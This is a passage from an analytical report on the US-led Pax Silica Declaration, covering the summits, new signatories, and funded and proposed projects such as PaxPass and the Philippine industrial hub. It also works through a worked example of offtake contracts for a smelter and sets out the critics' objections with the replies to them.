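It is harder to tell whether participants discussed offtake agreements. Decode39 lists four main topics for the summit: higher output, long-term offtake agreements, a joint response to dumping and overcapacity, and fewer coercive dependencies. AllMind's advance summary has almost the same list, which suggests that both drew on State Department material. Decode39 attended a briefing with Helberg and could have heard him confirm these topics, but it does not attribute the list to him.

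Dumping probably came up, since the Declaration the delegations had just signed has a paragraph about it. It is less certain that offtake agreements came up, because the Declaration does not mention them. They would have been a natural subject for a meeting of mineral producers and manufacturers, and Helberg was arguing for them by February, but no participating government has reported discussing or concluding any on 12 December.

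Helberg's remarks after the event about Taiwan's role, which Focus Taiwan reported, indicate that the meeting had separate sessions and covered manufacturing and semiconductors. The South Korean delegate also raised critical minerals, but it is less clear whether they had their own session. The organisers have not published a full agenda, so the number of sessions, their length and who led them are unknown.

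South Korea has given the most specific account of what its delegate said. According to her ministry's press release, Kim Jina, the second vice foreign minister, argued for cooperation along the whole supply chain, from energy and critical minerals to manufacturing, AI infrastructure and logistics. She offered Korean companies' strengths in batteries, semiconductors and energy. Batteries are not among the Declaration's eight layers, though they could come under manufacturing or energy. By mentioning them, Kim also promoted an industry in which Korean firms compete directly with Chinese ones.

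Singapore described the meeting differently. MDDI said the discussions covered collaboration and investment in "key sectors of the emerging digital economy", with possible openings for companies and investors. At the signing, Chng Kai Fong called the Declaration "forward-looking", spoke of harnessing technologies like AI "for the Public Good", and stressed cooperation with the private sector. He did not mention dependencies, dumping or China in his published remarks. A digital ministry would naturally emphasise the digital economy, but that emphasis also suited a country that trades heavily with both China and the United States.

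Japan's foreign ministry gave the broadest summary. It wrote that the participants discussed "various subjects pertaining to economic security", including stronger supply chains for AI, and that Japan "actively participated". It did not report what Akahori said or which proposals he supported.

These accounts are compatible, but each government was describing its own contributions. None reports an argument or a request that another delegation turned down. There is no comparable public account of what the Dutch or Emirati representatives said, though their remarks might have explained why they were not signing.

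Helberg's comments suggest that the meeting left most practical questions open. Before the signing, he told reporters that the world was moving from "just in time" supply, in which companies hold little stock and rely on prompt deliveries, to "strategically aligned" supply. AFP found the American side vague about how this would work. Asked the following week whether members would share information, Helberg said his team was considering it and still working out which ideas it could advance quickly. He meant both information about individual projects and ways to make the whole supply chain more transparent.

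## What follow-up was announced, and what came of it

Before the delegations met, Helberg apparently directed US diplomats to follow up the summit by looking for infrastructure projects and coordinating economic-security practices with partner governments, according to the advance summary by AllMind AI. Werner reported the same two tasks a week after the summit. The text of the instruction does not appear to be public.

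### Two tracks and no named project

Helberg again separated policy from projects in a talk at the Hudson Institute in late January. On policy, he wanted members to agree on which technologies are sensitive and which infrastructure is critical. He said American companies would be tying their supply chains to these countries, and Washington did not want to learn that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. He also wanted joint measures against dumping and a "pro-innovation agenda" on AI. Talks had begun on preferential market access for minerals, but he admitted there was "still a long ways to go" on dumping and the shared definitions.

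The project track covered logistics and industrial capacity (factories, refineries and chip plants). Private companies would run the projects, while governments removed regulatory obstacles and created incentives. Two or more countries would pilot a project, and the whole group would adopt whatever worked. On 5 January, in the U.S. State Department briefing, Helberg had promised "investment pipelines" for minerals, chip plants and computing centres. In February he told Congress that the United States and its partners would issue joint requests for proposals (public invitations for companies to bid), according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*.

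No one seems to have announced a specific project on 12 December. ORF America complained soon afterwards that the launch had included no private-sector projects, policy incentives or mechanisms for working together. It also said that experts and officials privately called the preparations extremely rushed. Seven weeks after the summit, when his host at Hudson asked for examples, Helberg named no project from the summit and said it was hard to preview projects "while they're still coming together".

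He also promised working groups and more members. In December he had told reporters that new partners might join early in 2026, and that sensitive conversations with Taiwan were continuing.

### How one smelter could serve rival partners

Several of the partners compete with one another, but Helberg says they would help build each other's industries by doing different jobs. Heydarian, in *Philippines’ bet on shaky investment pledges from the US risks China’s ire*, quotes him telling an online critic that the point was to work with countries "who are good at doing different things". At Hudson he gave the example of African minerals going to Korean refineries, with Nvidia and Apple as the final customers. Offtake agreements would help sustain such a supply chain.

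A hypothetical smelter in Australia produces 10,000 tonnes of metal a year. Its costs, including loan repayments, are $9,000 a tonne, or $90 million a year. At a market price of $10,000 a tonne, it makes a profit of $10 million a year. If a subsidised competitor floods the market and the price drops to $6,000, the smelter's revenue falls to $60 million and it loses $30 million a year. The risk of such a loss puts a bank off lending to the smelter.

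Suppose a Korean battery maker and a Japanese electronics company have each agreed in advance to buy 4,000 tonnes a year at $9,500 a tonne. Their contracts bring in $76 million a year whatever the market price. The smelter sells its other 2,000 tonnes at the slump price for $12 million, so its loss shrinks from $30 million to $2 million. It can probably survive that, and the bank can lend against the contracts. The two buyers can still compete with each other, since both gain from having a second source of metal.

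The drawback is that during the slump the two buyers pay $28 million a year more than the market rate, while a rival that signed no contract pays only the market rate. They could avoid this by fixing only the quantity and paying the market price, but then the smelter would lose as much as before. Someone has to pay to protect the smelter, so the scheme may still need a subsidy, a tariff or a minimum price. It also doesn't settle which country gets the smelter, and partners may well fight over that.

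### New signatories, and when the Dutch signed

Helberg kept his promise of new members. Qatar and the UAE signed in mid-January, and India followed on 20 February at an AI summit in New Delhi (Open Magazine, *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Bhandari argues that the occasion suited the declaration, which mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. Qatar's decision to join was more surprising, because Israel had already signed and the two countries are deeply hostile to each other.

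Start Magazine's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* also lists Sweden, Finland, Norway and the Philippines among the signatories at the time of the second summit in June. With the original seven and the three that joined in January and February, that makes 14, which matches the figure in a summary of Helberg's May interview on the podcast *No Priors*.

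Greece does not fit this count. Open Magazine's *India Backs AI Supply Chain Security Push* (2026) gives a State Department list from February that includes Greece, but reports from June describe it as a new member. Greece had earlier signed a separate economic security declaration with the United States, which Helberg mentioned on 5 January. The department may have counted that declaration by mistake.

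Taiwan's talks ended in a compromise on 27 January 2026, when Taiwan endorsed the Declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States but did not sign the Declaration. This gave Washington Taiwan's public support, and the other members did not have to decide whether to sign the same document as Taiwan.

The Netherlands signed on 24 June 2026. Its government announced that day that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had signed "today" in Washington, with Helberg present. It also said Sjoerdsma had revealed the decision on "23 July", which must be a slip for 23 June. That would explain why Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the Dutch joined on the 23rd.

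The State Department's February list also leaves the Netherlands out, which is further evidence against the December date that van Gerven and others gave.

### The second summit

The State Department held a second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It was much larger than the first. Technology companies, investors and officials from at least two dozen countries came to the US Institute of Peace, Jewish Insider reported in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

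Helberg announced nine new parties. The European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had already joined, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were to sign that week. Jewish Insider put the new total at 22, which is the correct number of countries but leaves out the EU.

Other counts are slightly higher. The State Department's list had ten newcomers, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert gives the same number. Bean, writing after the summit, counts 24 countries plus the EU, which matches the 25 signatories that ITIF reports for August. At least one country that Helberg did not name must have signed around the time of the summit, and another may have signed later.

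The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate document from the summit published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 35 signatories, a total that is easy to confuse with the Declaration's. It expresses governments' desire for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. Italy signed this statement, as Decode39 reported in *America’s new tech doctrine is built around allies*, but had not joined the Declaration at that point.

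The AI statement is the clearest result of the policy track, and probably the easiest to get. MLex describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg had asked for this "pro-innovation agenda" in January, and it did not require any government to change its customs duties or block a port sale. He said little at the summit about the dangers of AI. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes him as viewing danger "in a practical way", as a threat to infrastructure and cyber security.

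The harder policy promises have produced less. Members appear not to have published a shared list of sensitive technologies or created a joint mechanism against dumping. The November 2026 declaration included the working groups, about ten months after Helberg promised them.

### Which projects have money, and which exist

The Philippine industrial hub is the largest proposed project. The *No Priors* summary describes a 4,000-acre site, about 16 square kilometres, that the State Department would hold as diplomatic property. Companies there would work on robotics, rare-earth processing and other critical minerals, and the US government would copy the model elsewhere if it covered its costs. Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed Helberg, calls it an "AI-native industrial hub".

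Bean gives the area as 40,000 acres, which is probably a misprint. In mid-2026 he still called the site "proposed" and wrote that partnerships with American and multinational companies were not yet finalised. Heydarian is harsher, as he considers the promises speculative and warns that Manila is risking China's anger for them.

The Philippine government may have had good reasons to sign anyway. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* cites a 2026 survey in which 76.8 percent of Filipino respondents would choose the United States over China if they had to pick one. The article suggests Manila saw joining as an easy way to show it was working with Washington. If so, the accession is little evidence of whether the hub will succeed.

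The United States set up the Pax Silica Fund with $250 million for infrastructure and critical minerals, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. In CFR's *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Helberg said he had created it with the officials who run foreign assistance, to "leverage public dollars". He needs that leverage because a single advanced chip factory costs many times the whole fund. Bean mentioned proposed investment through Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati firm Mubadala, but was still waiting for the fund's first successes.

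PaxPass, a smaller scheme, directly addresses the logistics promise. It is an application meant to speed AI-related goods through ports and customs, starting with the Panama Canal. Helberg announced $50 million for it at the June summit. Bean writes that the administration asked Congress for $50 billion, which is almost certainly another slip, since a request a thousand times larger would have been widely reported. The State Department had published a notice of funding opportunity, inviting organisations to apply for the money. A later phase would extend the scheme to India and other countries, including Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica. Bean thinks its tracking data could also help governments enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips.

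Helberg announced two other ventures in June. The Foundry School, a partnership with Stanford University, would train engineers and manufacturing managers and write a curriculum for other members to use. The United States and Kazakhstan also planned an economic security zone to protect mineral supplies.

| Project | Announced | Funded | Built or operating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine industrial hub | By May 2026 | No confirmed company investment | No construction reported | Bean |
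| Pax Silica Fund | By June 2026 | $250 million reported | Fund set up, no completed investment reported | IO+ |
| PaxPass | June 2026 | $50 million committed | No working service reported | Jewish Insider |
| Foundry School | June 2026 | No amount reported | No classes reported | Jewish Insider |
| Kazakhstan zone | June 2026 | No amount reported | Planned only | Jewish Insider |

Bean suggested that by the first anniversary, in December 2026, Washington should be able to show investment announcements, offtake agreements for particular minerals, groundbreakings or a line in the federal budget. No groundbreaking or signed offtake agreement appears to be on the public record, but the most detailed assessments date from the summer, so a more recent deal could be missing from them.

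### The critics and the replies

Bean, who wrote the sceptical ORF America article in December, takes a more favourable view in his mid-2026 article. He lists the usual complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent about whom it admits. But he still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind, because Washington can make a separate arrangement with each partner based on what that partner does well.

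The lack of obligations made it easier to join. IO+ points out that the Dutch can coordinate on supply chains and export controls without owing any money or accepting legal limits. Twenty-five parties would be unlikely to agree to a treaty on dumping within eight months. But a bank financing a smelter needs someone who is bound to buy the metal, and a declaration of intent does not bind anyone. The companies or governments involved would have to write those obligations into separate contracts.

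Helberg defended the group's focus by arguing that a broad membership lets small groups take on particular jobs. He called this approach "plurilateral, not multilateral", meaning that only the countries with something to contribute would join each project. Panama fits this approach because of its canal and Kazakhstan because of its minerals, but the absence of Canada and Mexico is much harder to explain.

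Some members also have close ties to China. At Hudson, a journalist asked whether countries such as Kazakhstan were too "on the fence" to include. Helberg said probably not, because minerals are less sensitive than chip manufacturing. That distinction is reasonable for a mining country, but less reassuring about the Gulf states, which want advanced American chips. He had already rejected a "purity test" for partners, saying that Washington would "quickly run out of friends", and promised strict safeguards instead, but he did not say what they were.

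The Elcano Royal Institute sees a hierarchy in the American system, in which allies help build the technology and clients only buy access to it. Helberg told the Financial Times in June that Israel and the UAE were a "really strong counterexample" to the charge that the initiative served only American interests, because both had used American technology to build up their own industries. He has a point about those two, but both were unusually well placed to benefit, and their experience may not be a good guide for Costa Rica or the Philippines.

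Trump's trade policy could do more damage than any of these problems. Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*, which covers a February hearing, cites a Politico report that European diplomats and Canada thought the initiative's future was uncertain because of the president's rhetoric on tariffs and Greenland. When a Politico reporter asked Helberg at Hudson whether an erratic foreign policy was deterring allies, he replied that tariffs were "probably our biggest source of leverage".

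He may be right that tariffs get governments to negotiate, but persuading companies to build factories is harder. Bean noted in December that investments in chip plants and mineral processing often take five to ten years, while the administration had three left. A company deciding whether to build a refinery has to guess what American tariffs will be long after Helberg has left office.
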